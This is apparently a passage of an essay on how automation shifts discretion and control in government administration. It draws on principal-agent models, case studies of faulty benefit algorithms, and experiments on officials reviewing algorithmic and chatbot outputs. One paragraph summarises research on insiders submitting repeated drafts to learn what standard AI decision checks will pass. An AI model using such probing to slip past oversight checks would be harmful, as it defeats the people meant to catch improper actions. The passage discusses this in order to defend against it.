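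Suppose a minister knows enough to judge 10% of cases, and the official handling them knows enough to judge 90%, independently of the minister. The minister decides 10% of cases. The official in effect decides 81% (0.9 × 0.9), although the minister signs every one, and in the remaining 9% neither knows enough to act. Aghion and Tirole list conditions that move real authority down the hierarchy, including overloaded superiors, urgent decisions and control shared among several superiors, all of which are common in government.

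A minister who knows more is better able to overrule officials, but an official who expects to be overruled gains less from investigating and so investigates less. The principal in Aghion and Tirole's model therefore faces a trade-off between control and initiative, and may do better by leaving some matters to the official.

Software can reduce or increase the real authority of people who hold formal authority. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that an AI system that proposes options to managers and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if the managers keep the right to sign off. But a minister can also use software to read files that only caseworkers used to read, as the US health department's leaders can with their tools for searching grants. The minister's 10% might then become 30%, with no change in anybody's formal powers.

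### Why incompetent officials are harder to command

In Aghion and Tirole's model, officials carry out a chosen project without trouble. Huber and McCarty's *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance* instead assumes that officials often fail to produce the outcome they intend. For instance, the head of a pension agency may set clear eligibility rules, but subordinates may favour their friends, refuse people who qualify or not come to work.

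The model places every policy on a single line, which might measure how lenient an office is with claimants who earned slightly too much. A legislature passes a law setting the lowest and highest outcomes it will allow, and a president can veto it. The official then attempts an action, and the outcome differs from the attempt by a random error of at most Ω in either direction, with small errors more likely than large ones. A larger Ω means a less competent administration. Politicians can see the outcome but not the attempted action, so this is a case of hidden action.

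Two more quantities determine how the official responds.

- π is the expected punishment for an outcome outside the legal limits. It equals the chance γ that the legislature catches the official, multiplied by the penalty δ.
- θ measures how much the official cares about the choice of action, given that politicians may replace the outcome anyway. With probability γ the legislature gets its own preferred outcome, for example through a court ruling, and with probability β the president does. The official's outcome stands the rest of the time, and θ = 2(1 − β − γ).

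Now suppose the law has pushed the official a distance d away from the action they would like best. If they move back by a tiny step, they gain θd for each unit of movement, because the loss from an unwelcome policy grows with the square of the distance. But the step also makes an illegal outcome more likely. The error distribution is a triangle whose peak has height 1/Ω, so the chance of a violation rises by at most 1/Ω per unit, and the expected punishment by at most π/Ω. The official will stay put only if the gain from moving back is no greater than the extra punishment:

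θd ≤ π/Ω, which means d ≤ π/(θΩ).

This is the furthest any law can move the official when the expected punishment is fairly small. If θ = 1, π = 0.4 and Ω = 2, the limit is 0.4/2 = 0.2. If the administration becomes more competent and Ω falls to 1, the limit rises to 0.4. Halving the errors doubles the range of actions the legislature can obtain, with the same penalty and the same chance of catching violations.

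Huber and McCarty's first proposition confirms these figures. It gives the limit as π/(θΩ) whenever π is less than θΩ². Here π is 0.4, while θΩ² is 4 in the first case and 1 in the second. This formula no longer applies at higher levels of competence. If Ω halves again to 0.5, θΩ² falls to 0.25, and a second formula in the proposition gives a limit of about 0.70 instead of 0.8. Even an official who never made a mistake would not move further than about 0.89, because beyond that point the official does better by ignoring the law and accepting the punishment. Competence therefore makes the existing penalties more effective but cannot replace them.

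The head of a very badly run office will often break the law whatever they attempt, so trying to comply does little to avoid punishment, and they may as well pursue the policy they prefer. In a well-run office, by contrast, moving towards that policy makes a violation much more likely. A stricter law does not solve the problem, because past a certain point the incompetent official gives up on complying and returns to the action they like best. In the two cases with small punishments, the legislature can move the official's action as far as possible only by setting a limit that the official will break half the time.

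Huber and McCarty call this the compliance effect and distinguish it from the more obvious efficiency effect, which is that a programme is worth less if officials run it badly. With the model's squared losses, random errors reduce everyone's payoff by Ω²/6 on average, or about 0.67 when Ω is 2 and 0.17 when it is 1. Both effects discourage legislatures from passing new laws. The compliance effect matters even when legislatures are only amending an old programme, which the same officials would run equally badly with or without the amendment.

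Huber and McCarty's argument implies that politicians should prefer competent officials, even those who disagree with them, and that better administration should lead to more detailed laws. The second implication is compatible with Fukuyama's view that capable officials should have more autonomy, because Fukuyama was describing what would produce good government, while Huber and McCarty were describing what politicians are able to do. A legislature may well use an improved administration to give more detailed orders than is wise.

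### How much to trust the model

The historical evidence fits the model but is a weak test of it. In the decade before the Pendleton Act of 1883, which began to replace patronage with a professional civil service, Congress made an average of about 240 changes to the US Code in each two-year term. In the following decade the average was about 340, and by 1920, when the reform covered 80% of federal staff, it had passed 1,300. Huber and McCarty say these figures do not establish a causal link. The country and its economy also changed enormously in those years.

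A more serious limitation is that everyone in the model knows equally well which policies lead to which outcomes. Huber and McCarty acknowledge that officials at the top of an agency often know more, which also worried Weber. A reform that halves errors by handing work to a few specialists might therefore increase political control through the compliance effect but also reduce it by moving real authority to the specialists, which the model doesn't cover.

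Politicians may also want less competent officials. Sisak and Swank (2026), in *Trust and Policy Capacity*, model officials who design policies and politicians who decide whether to carry them out. In a polarised society, a politician sceptical of new policies may appoint less capable officials to weaken the state's ability to design them, and so influence what later governments choose to do. The politician loses some control over the administration today but makes it harder for opponents to use it after an election.

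A related article, *Bureaucratic capacity, delegation, and political reform* (2004), found that countries with weak bureaucracies can remain unreformed because their politicians gain little from reforming either the bureaucracy or institutions such as the courts. One possible reason, based on the formula, is that stronger enforcement achieves less where officials are incompetent. Raising π by 0.1 extends the range by 0.1 when Ω is 1 but by only 0.05 when Ω is 2. Greater competence likewise achieves less where enforcement is weak. A government that buys accurate software without improving its auditors and courts may therefore gain less control than it expected.

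### When automation would strengthen command

The optimistic argument about automation follows from the compliance effect, but it needs three premises:

1. Software reduces the gap between what an administration attempts and what happens.
2. The delegate's aims stay where they were.
3. Violations are no harder to detect and punish.

If all three conditions hold, the law can move the administration further, and command grows stronger. To see what happens when they don't all hold, suppose the legislature wants an outcome of 0 and the official prefers 0.3. Setting β = 0.3, γ = 0.2 and δ = 2 gives the same θ of 1 and π of 0.4 as before. The table shows how close to 0 a law can bring the official's intended action.

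| Situation | Ω | Official's preference | Furthest the law can move it | Nearest action to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 2 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| All three premises hold | 1 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Errors rise instead | 3 | 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Errors halve, but aims move away | 1 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Errors halve, but so does detection | 1 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

In these examples, if any one premise fails, the legislature has less control than it had before automation. The numbers are invented, so the examples show that this can happen but not how often.

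#### Do errors fall?

The two Senegalese trials had opposite results, so whether the first premise holds depends on the task. It also depends on how people respond to the software. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model by giving the principal an AI system that sometimes identifies the best choice. In this model, the human puts in less effort as the system improves, because that effort affects the result less often.

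A moderately good system can then be worse than none. In one of the paper's examples, human effort responds strongly to incentives, and the official's favourite option is worth 90% as much to the principal as the best one. Without AI, the official always investigates and the principal gets 0.9 of the maximum. If a system that finds the best option half the time takes over decisions, the official's effort falls by half. The principal then gets 0.5 from the system plus 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 from the official, a total of 0.725. The system has to find the best option about 89% of the time before the principal does better with it than without it. Officials who cared about their work for its own sake would reduce their effort less, so a weaker system might still help.

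The single number Ω also does not distinguish scattered mistakes from shared ones. Different caseworkers make different mistakes, but a programming mistake repeats in every case it affects. An average error rate from a trial is a poor measure of the risk of shared mistakes.

#### Do aims stay put?

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) points out that a system's outputs can diverge from the principal's goals because of biased training data, model errors or a badly defined objective. This can happen even if the system has no goals of its own. Vendors and standard products can also limit the principal's control over the terms of the delegation. For example, if a department wants to pay every eligible carer but its supplier tunes the system to minimise overpayments, the administration in effect shifts towards refusing claims, even if no official wanted that.

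Automation can also bring the agent's aims closer to the principal's. The formula in Dakar made no allowances out of sympathy for retired owners, which a government that wanted the tax code applied as written would see as an improvement. In the table's example, if a system with an effective preference of 0.1 replaced the official, the legislature would have little to correct.

Administrative law offers some guidance because it already deals with delegates that know more than their overseers and may drift from their original purpose. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, suggests adapting administrative law's rules on what a legislature may delegate, and by what process, to the delegation of AI governance to AI systems. Punishment is harder to adapt because a penalty may have no effect on software, so it has to fall on the people responsible for the software.

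#### Are violations as easy to detect?

The premise about detection affects the model's result more than the other two do, because γ enters the model twice. If the chance of catching a violation falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the expected punishment halves to 0.2. The official's own outcome also becomes more likely to stand, which raises θ to 1.2. When Ω is 1, the range is then 0.2/1.2, or about 0.17, compared with 0.2 before automation. A fall in detection to about 0.12 is enough to cancel the entire benefit of halving the errors.

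Software can make misconduct easier to detect, as the fingerprint machines' records did with Jharkhand's grain dealers. Digital logs can do the same for officials, if somebody reads them. But a claimant who receives a result without reasons may not realise that anything is wrong, and fewer caseworkers see the file. Politicians may then have to rely more on active inspection (police patrols) and less on complaints (fire alarms).

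Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, adds a problem that better records alone cannot solve. Governments that use AI for official decisions need standard checks that pass or flag each action. These checks expose open violations, but an insider who can submit repeated drafts also learns what will pass. If each draft has an independent 5% chance of both passing and achieving an improper purpose, the chance that at least one of twenty will do so is 64%. Peterson is chiefly concerned with a new government that inherits the checks and uses them to weaken limits on its own power, but a senior official could use the same method against a minister.

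In Peterson's model, the first standard rules remove the most blatant abuses, but later ones add less protection and make the boundary easier to learn. Beyond some point, further standardisation increases the overall risk. This result depends on assumptions about how quickly the benefits decline, which nobody has yet measured in a real agency. The increase in risk comes from uniform criteria, which help insiders, while records that help overseers only reduce risk in the model. The model also supports limiting how many drafts anyone can test, separating the people who run the checks from those who act on the results, and giving courts or other reviewers the means to reverse harmful decisions quickly.

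## Where discretion goes when decisions are automated

Automation often moves discretion from the officials who handle cases to the people who design the system. In Dakar, researchers chose the eighteen features used to value a building, and the officials who entered those features no longer decided what it was worth. Ministers gain control from this shift only if they can supervise the designers better than they supervised the caseworkers.

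### From the counter to the system

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that front-line officials make policy as well as carry it out. A welfare worker has to judge whether an applicant could hold down a job, usually with many other applicants waiting. The routines and shortcuts that workers develop under this pressure largely determine who gets what, and so become the policy in practice, even if the legislature intended something else.

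*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis 2002) uses Lipsky's idea of street-level bureaucracy to describe how computers changed two Dutch agencies. The student grants department began as one. Its officials knew many of the students and had great freedom in setting their grants. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that the student could afford university.

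The department installed computers in the mid-1960s and gradually became a screen-level bureaucracy, where officials work through a computer that structures each case. Automating one step forced the department to standardise the earlier steps. A computer can print a decision only from a fixed list of outcomes, which requires fixed categories of student, and these determine which questions go on the application form. By the early 1980s, officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. A 1986 law then set out the assessment in detail, and clerks who typed in forms replaced the officials who had awarded the grants.

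In a system-level bureaucracy, nobody handles routine cases. The grants agency was moving towards this by the end of the 1990s, as students began to enter their own data and the system drew on tax and municipal records. The remaining staff would design and maintain systems, answer questions or deal with objections.

Dutch speeding fines changed more abruptly. Before 1990, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a traffic sign was missing. Under the new system, cameras photograph number plates and a central agency sends out fixed fines without anyone looking at the case. Drivers can appeal, but the law no longer allows a reduction for a missing sign.

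Bovens and Zouridis confined their argument to large agencies that process thousands of similar cases, and did not assume that it applied to teaching or nursing. The argument works best for laws with an if-then structure, because a law that only lists interests for an official to weigh is hard to turn into code. Zouridis and Bovens (2020) later extended the idea to organisations that use data science to direct their resources. The designers of these systems must also set thresholds, such as the risk score above which a claim goes to an investigator.

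### How a programmer settles an ambiguous rule

Suppose a law allows a payment to carers whose earnings "do not normally exceed £200 a week". A caseworker can ask why a carer's pay went up and judge whether the rise is normal, but a programmer has to turn "normally" into a calculation before the first claim arrives. The table applies three possible calculations to two invented carers.

| How the code tests earnings | Carer who earns £150 a week, but £350 every fourth week | Carer who earns £100 a week for 39 weeks, then £400 for 13 |
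|---|---|---|
| Each week separately | Loses the payment one week in four | Loses it for 13 weeks |
| Average of the last four weeks | Always keeps it (average £200) | Loses it for 14 weeks |
| Average of the last 52 weeks | Always keeps it (average £200) | Always keeps it (average £175) |

All three are plausible readings of the law, and the legislature did not choose between them. Small technical details also affect who qualifies. If pay were averaged over five weeks, the first carer would lose the payment whenever two of the better-paid weeks fell in the same period, because the average would then be £230. If the department's database stores only monthly pay, whoever designed it has already ruled out the weekly test.

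Real systems contain similar choices. According to Bovens and Zouridis, the designers of the Dutch grants system coded one interpretation of the rules on travel expenses, which the administrative court later rejected. The legal scholar Danielle Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), describes an online application form in Florida that in 2005 had no option for a relative claiming on a child's behalf. State law allowed such claims, but the form was the only way to apply, and caseworkers could not bypass it. The state agreed to correct the form after a lawsuit. Nobody had formally refused these relatives, so they had no ordinary refusal to appeal.

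Bovens and Zouridis concluded that designers' discretion is mainly a problem of political control. Unlike caseworkers, who apply general rules to individual people, designers help to write the rules, which is normally the legislature's job. They therefore proposed that parliaments review how an agency intends to turn a law into software, and that agencies publish their decision trees so citizens can check them.

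### Colorado's nine hundred wrong rules

Colorado's benefits system shows how far code can depart from the law. It determines eligibility for programmes such as food stamps and Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes. State programmers translated the law into tables of rules, and a private company built the software that applied them. Citron found that programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system between September 2004 and April 2007.

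One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer by applying income and asset limits neither federal nor state law authorised. Another refused pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility". Other errors gave benefits to ineligible people, such as a rule that gave food stamps to students who did not work the 20 hours a week federal law required. In total, the system made hundreds of thousands of incorrect decisions and calculations.

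Citron attributes such errors partly to programmers' lack of expertise in benefits law and partly to the difficulty of turning complicated provisions into yes-or-no questions. For example, federal law limited unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions. A programmer might be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions.

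The programmers probably did not mean to make policy, but their mistakes had the same effect as new legislation. An accidental change in the code skips the public notice and comment that American law normally requires before an agency changes a rule. The legislature loses control because officials no longer carry out its law, and the public misses a chance to hold the agency to account because nobody knows the rule has changed.

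Caseworkers responded by entering fictitious data to make the system produce the right result. Officials published 5,943 pages of instructions for working around its faults. Caseworkers' discretion had returned in a worse form, because the files now contained false information that a later auditor might take as fact. In 2005, newspapers reported the error affecting cancer patients, but the state took about two years to fix it.

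Colorado still uses the system, according to the Colorado Center on Law and Policy's *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (2025). The Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026) found that a moderately complex application could require county workers to go through 80 screens and copy data between them by hand. These later difficulties concern the state's reach more than its discretion, because they delay help for families whose eligibility may not be in doubt.

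### The Arkansas home-care algorithm

Arkansas automated a decision that depended much more on professional judgement. Its Medicaid programme pays for carers to help disabled people at home with tasks such as eating and washing. Nurses used to assess how many hours of help each person needed. In January 2016, the state's Department of Human Services began to calculate the hours with an algorithm that used answers to a standard questionnaire. The federal government had approved the new programme on the understanding that the state would adopt an objective tool.

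Many people's care hours fell sharply. Seven recipients sued in January 2017, alleging an average cut of 43%, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. *The Automated Administrative State* (Citron and Calo, 2020) reports that the system reduced one amputee's care because he had "no foot problems". That was literally true, but any nurse who visited him would have understood that the missing foot increased his needs.

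The algorithm also contained mistakes. The Markup (2020) reported that the company implementing it had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which reduced the hours of hundreds of people. Lawyers discovered this only through litigation. Citron and Calo describe testimony in a related federal case in which officials admitted they did not know how the system worked. The nurses' discretion had passed to designers whom the department could not supervise.

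In May 2018, a state judge barred the department from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted a rule allowing it to do so. The public notice of the original rule had not explained the nature and significance of the change. The ruling had limited effect because it enforced the procedure for adopting rules and did not decide whether the formula allocated care fairly. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reports that, in the same week, a legislative committee approved an emergency rule the department had proposed. The state's highest court later overturned a contempt order in the dispute. The chief justice dissented, writing that the department appeared to have circumvented the ruling. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, he noted that the department had not shown that it had asked federal officials whether it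 could use another method.

### The case for fixed rules, and its limits

Coded rules have advantages over the officials they replace. A grants system cannot be swayed by the sight of a student's car, and it gives a girl and a boy in the same circumstances the same amount unless somebody has programmed it to do otherwise. Citron, despite her criticism of Colorado, accepts that automation is preferable where consistency matters more than individual judgement. She also suggests that programmers' mistakes are likely to help some people and hurt others, whereas a prejudiced official would consistently harm the same group.

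People can also inspect a coded rule. Citron could identify Colorado's errors largely because the state kept notes of every correction to its tables. No comparable record exists of the mistaken beliefs of several hundred caseworkers. But someone has to look for the errors, which is more likely after a disaster on Colorado's scale than when a mistake affects a few claimants. Colorado's system also lacked an audit trail showing which facts and rules had led to each decision, so claimants could not easily trace a refusal to a faulty line in the tables.

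Nobody can list in advance every circumstance that should affect a decision. The designers of the Dutch speeding fines system could have added an exception for missing speed limit signs, but they would then have needed another for a driver taking a dying passenger to hospital, and so on. Bovens and Zouridis argue that applying a rule without regard to circumstances can itself be arbitrary. A system that relies only on the camera's reading treats two drivers who were going equally fast the same way, even if only one of them could have known the limit.

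The usual compromise is to automate ordinary cases and give people a way to reach an official who can use discretion. Bovens and Zouridis recommend hardship clauses, which allow an official to depart from a rule when applying it would be plainly unjust. Citron would leave decisions to officials wherever the law provides that they "may" act or must weigh conflicting aims. Software could still list the factors to consider and require officials to record their reasons.

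This compromise depends on the official using the discretion. Bovens and Zouridis cite research showing that the legal quality of decisions improved when software supported the whole decision. Most of the remaining errors occurred when the software covered only part of the decision and officials relied on it too much. Bovens and Zouridis therefore suggest that the screen-level stage may be the worst of the three from a constitutional point of view.

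Ease of automation can also distort the choice between rules and judgement. Citron reports an account from Massachusetts of computer specialists dissuading officials from adopting benefits policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate. If this is common, software affects which laws a government is willing to make as well as how it applies them. Ministers may then seem to have more control because the administration does exactly what they ask, even though they have stopped asking for things it cannot easily do.

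### Is an automated output a "decision"?

Courts usually review decisions, so it matters whether an output that no official thought about counts as one. An Australian tax case raised this question in 2018. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, and had asked the Tax Office to cancel the interest. An officer typed details into a template, and the computer system produced and sent a letter that the officer had not read. In it, the Tax Office agreed to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, "inclusive of" estimated interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed from a bank and paid on time. The Tax Office later maintained that it had never decided to cancel the rest of the interest.

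In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three Federal Court of Australia judges agreed with the Tax Office that it had not decided to cancel the interest on a tax debt. They held that such a decision required an officer to reach a conclusion through a mental process and to express it outwardly in some way. The officer had not reached a conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision, even though the natural reading of the Tax Office's letter was that the lump sum would settle the whole debt. The majority acknowledged that this might seem unfair but thought it was unlikely to happen very often.

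Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal meaning of a decision has to change as automated systems take over work that once needed human thought. In his view, the court should ask whether the agency was following its normal practices and whether the world at large would understand its act as a decision. Otherwise an agency could disown a letter sent in its name by pointing to what its officer had privately intended. The High Court refused permission for a further appeal in October 2018 (The Tax Institute, 2018).

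If courts applied the majority's test to full automation, a claimant refused a benefit by software might have no decision to challenge, because the refusal involved no mental process. *Pintarich* does not establish this, since it concerned a letter that an officer had caused to be sent, and the majority accepted that its general description of a decision might not suit every legal question. *Deliberation and automation*, an academic article on the case, argues for a flexible and modern interpretation of "decision".

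Legislatures can avoid the problem by saying who is responsible for the output. The British law on carer's allowance makes an officer responsible for the computer's operation, and an Australian law on business names treats certain decisions made by computer as the agency's own. Such provisions give citizens something to appeal against, but they don't ensure that anyone can explain how the software reached its result.

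### Do language models bring discretion back?

Language models can use information that does not fit into a form. If the Arkansas amputee had written a paragraph about his daily life, a model might have recognised that "no foot problems" was misleading. A model could therefore return some discretion to the individual case, but the official at the counter would not get it back. The model's response would depend on its training, the agency's instructions and the documents the agency let it read, so its designers would still have much of the control.

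Their choices would also be harder to inspect than Colorado's tables. *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, mentions a state agency's claim that its AI system "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules. A reviewer can compare a written rule with the statute line by line. If a system has learnt the rules from examples or documents, the reviewer has to infer what it learnt by testing it on many cases, and may miss an error that affects only an unusual group.

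A language model can also be inconsistent, giving different answers to the same question. If a model approves a borderline claim in 90% of repeated runs, two people with identical files would get different results 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If it approves the claim in half of the runs, that figure rises to 50%. An agency can usually reduce this variation by making the model always choose its most probable output. Even then, two people in the same situation may get different results if one writes more fluently, and the model may repeat the same error across similar cases.

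Caseworkers are inconsistent too, so a fair test would compare the model with them. An agency could give the same past files to several caseworkers and run each file through the model several times, sometimes changing only details that should not matter, such as the claimant's writing style. It could then measure how often the caseworkers disagree with one another, how often the model's decision on a file changes between runs, and how often each departs from the result of a careful legal review.

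More consistency is not always an improvement. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka's view that a bureaucracy benefits from officials with different moral outlooks. One official may be strict and another sympathetic, and colleagues can question or correct each other's judgement. Schmitz and Bryson warn that widespread use of similar AI systems could reduce this variety, a loss that would appear as an improvement in a test of consistency. Their argument is about institutions, and they did not measure how models behave. Variety also does little for a claimant who happens to get the strict official.

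## Can officials correct the systems they review?

The usual safeguard against a bad output is an official who checks it before it takes effect, and some laws now require this check for important decisions. Ministers may hope that reviewers will keep a system's decisions consistent with their policy, while claimants mainly want a person who can give reasons. Most experiments on review measure only whether the final decision was accurate, so we learn more from them about reach and command than about accountability.

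The case for review rests on four premises:

1. The reviewer has relevant information that the system lacks.
2. The reviewer has the time and authority to use it.
3. The reviewer can tell good outputs from bad ones.
4. Nobody punishes the reviewer for disagreeing.

If any of these is false, officials may sign every decision and still have little real authority over them.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

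A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see how officials handle bad outputs. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the risk that a child will later be removed from home or reported again. A model calculates the score from government records about the family. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the screen labels the investigation "mandatory", although workers can decline it with a supervisor's approval.

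The fault gave the model wrong inputs, often zeros, so some families' scores were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with what the workers did up to the end of 2017.

The workers paid attention to the tool. They investigated 71% of the cases that belonged in the mandatory group, up from 58% before it arrived. But they also noticed many of its mistakes. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and only about 30% of the others. Visits to the families suggest that the workers judged well. Among the investigated families in that range, the county accepted for services more than half of those whose scores had been underestimated, compared with 15% of the others.

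False alarms were harder to resist. Workers investigated 66% of all cases that the screen labelled mandatory, and 57% of those labelled mandatory only because of the fault. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway, so the 57% figure does not measure how many investigations the fault caused.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well partly because they could open the original records, which were correct even when the model's inputs were wrong. The workers also had time to read the records and had learnt the job before the score existed. Workers who start with the score may never develop the same skill. The errors were probably also easier to catch because they were in the inputs, which workers could check against the file. The file would not show that a model had given too much weight to a correct record.

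### Time and authority

The policy scholar Ben Green has pointed out that human overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). An official who must review 200 outputs in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each.

Even without a deadline, a little extra work can discourage people from correcting a system's errors. The International AI Safety Report (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work. A government can easily create the same obstacle by letting officials accept an output with one click but requiring a written justification or a supervisor's signature to reject it.

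Supervisors can also overrule officials who reject a system's recommendation. US immigration officers used a risk tool when deciding whether to detain people, and in June 2017 the agency stopped the tool from recommending release. Officers then saw many more recommendations to detain but became only slightly more likely to override them. When they chose release, supervisors overruled them more often than before. The agency's leaders gained control over thousands of individual decisions by changing one setting, and two layers of human review did little to protect the people detained.

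### Do overrides improve decisions?

Reviewers can also spoil correct outputs. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, c the chance that a reviewer corrects a wrong one, and s the chance that the reviewer spoils a right one. Review reduces the number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × s.

Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of wrong outputs and spoils 4% of right ones. If the system gets 200 of 1,000 cases wrong, the reviewer corrects 120 and spoils 32, reducing the total errors to 112. If the system gets only 50 wrong, the same reviewer corrects 30 and spoils 38, raising the total to 58. A reviewer who was useful when the agency bought the system may therefore add errors overall once the system gets better.

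American bail judges seem to be in this position. They decide whether a defendant can go home before trial, and in many places they see an algorithm's estimate of the risk that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who often overrode the algorithm's recommendation.

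A judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, so the economists compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, for example, they estimated how much misconduct would have occurred if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done. But the court assigned cases to judges roughly at random, so the economists could estimate the risk among defendants whom strict judges detained by looking at similar defendants whom lenient judges released.

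On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The 10% who did better than the algorithm were similar to their colleagues in experience and politics and overrode it about as often, but fewer of them had worked in law enforcement.

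The better judges seem to have used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing about another defendant's arrest for a serious violent offence. Both groups had information the algorithm lacked, so the first premise was true of nearly all the judges, but few could tell which of that information was useful.

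The hotline workers may have done better because they could check a faulty score against records, whereas a judge cannot look up whether a defendant will return to court. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that research on excessive trust in machines has mostly covered diagnosis, where the correct answer is in principle available, while research on excessive distrust has mostly covered predictions of behaviour.

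### Automation bias and selective acceptance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. People may act on a wrong output, or miss a problem because the system did not flag it. This bias is easy to confuse with selective acceptance, in which people follow advice that fits what they already believe and reject the rest. A selective reviewer may override the system often and so look independent.

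Three Dutch experiments were designed to tell these apart. Participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not trust the algorithm more than the expert in either the first experiment (605 participants) or the second (904), though they may have trusted both too much. The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background, and participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. There was no significant difference in this effect between predictions from the algorithm and those from the expert.

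The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment showed no automation bias either, but they also showed no selective acceptance. A national scandal over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits had recently broken and may have made them more careful, so it is hard to know how officials would behave without such a scandal.

Dutch police officers did accept recommendations selectively, though not based on ethnicity. In *'Just like I thought'*, an experiment with a mock predictive policing system, officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on their trust. Such officers could correct a system when its mistakes look odd to them, but they would catch few of the mistakes they would make themselves.

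It can be hard to tell good judgement from rationalisation. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Staff disregarded middling scores and paid attention to very high or low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm relied too heavily on old records and certain risk factors. This might be a sound criticism, but staff could also use it to dismiss any score they disliked.

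Training may help officials correct the systems they review. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with a similar sample of the public. The cadets had a more realistic view of AI and were less prone to automation bias. But the academy selects its cadets, and the study did not assign training at random, so training may not explain the whole difference.

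### Caseworkers and language models

The hotline and bail studies are dated in one respect, because they concern numerical risk scores, whereas a language model gives the reviewer a fluent answer in plain English. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* uses bail data that start in October 2016.

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles non-profits who help people apply for benefits. In mid-2025, each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's food stamp rules. A control group worked alone. The others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, but the researchers had written the suggestions in advance and controlled how many were wrong.

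| Share of suggestions that were correct | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Caseworkers followed wrong suggestions from the chatbot and also rejected many correct ones. On easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two thirds. On the hardest questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right scored 65%, compared with 22% for the control group, but they would have scored 100% by agreeing every time. Improving the chatbot beyond about 80% accuracy brought smaller and smaller gains.

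The caseworkers were asked not to look anything up, so they lacked the resource that had helped the hotline workers. They also had to know the rules of many programmes, whereas a government eligibility officer can specialise. The results are therefore a better guide to whether people can judge an answer by reading it than to how well an office with a good manual would perform.

Real tools still make enough mistakes for this to matter. The actual chatbot on which the experiment was based answered 85% of the study's questions correctly. On another set of food stamp questions, Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* lists Claude Opus 5 first, with about 77%. Newer models may do better, but by the inequality above, reviewers would then have fewer errors to fix and more correct answers that they could mistakenly change.

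Officials' opinions of a tool are a poor guide to its value. For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) built a system with Colorado's labour department for staff who decide unemployment claims. These adjudicators often have to ask a worker or an employer for more facts, such as why the worker quit. The system used a language model to suggest follow-up topics and draft questions, which the adjudicator could edit or delete.

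In a randomised trial on real past claims, adjudicators who used the system rated it highly and wrote much better questions than those in the department's old files. But adjudicators without the system did just as well and were as quick. The most likely explanation is that everybody took more care during the trial. An agency that only compared its work before and after introducing the software would have credited the software with the improvement, so agencies also need a control group. The system may have made adjudicators more consistent with one another, which is a benefit if their decisions are correct.

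Reviewers may also stop using a tool that helps them. In a 14-week pilot of a caseworker chatbot in Los Angeles, use tended to fall over time, according to the Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*.

### Who gets the blame

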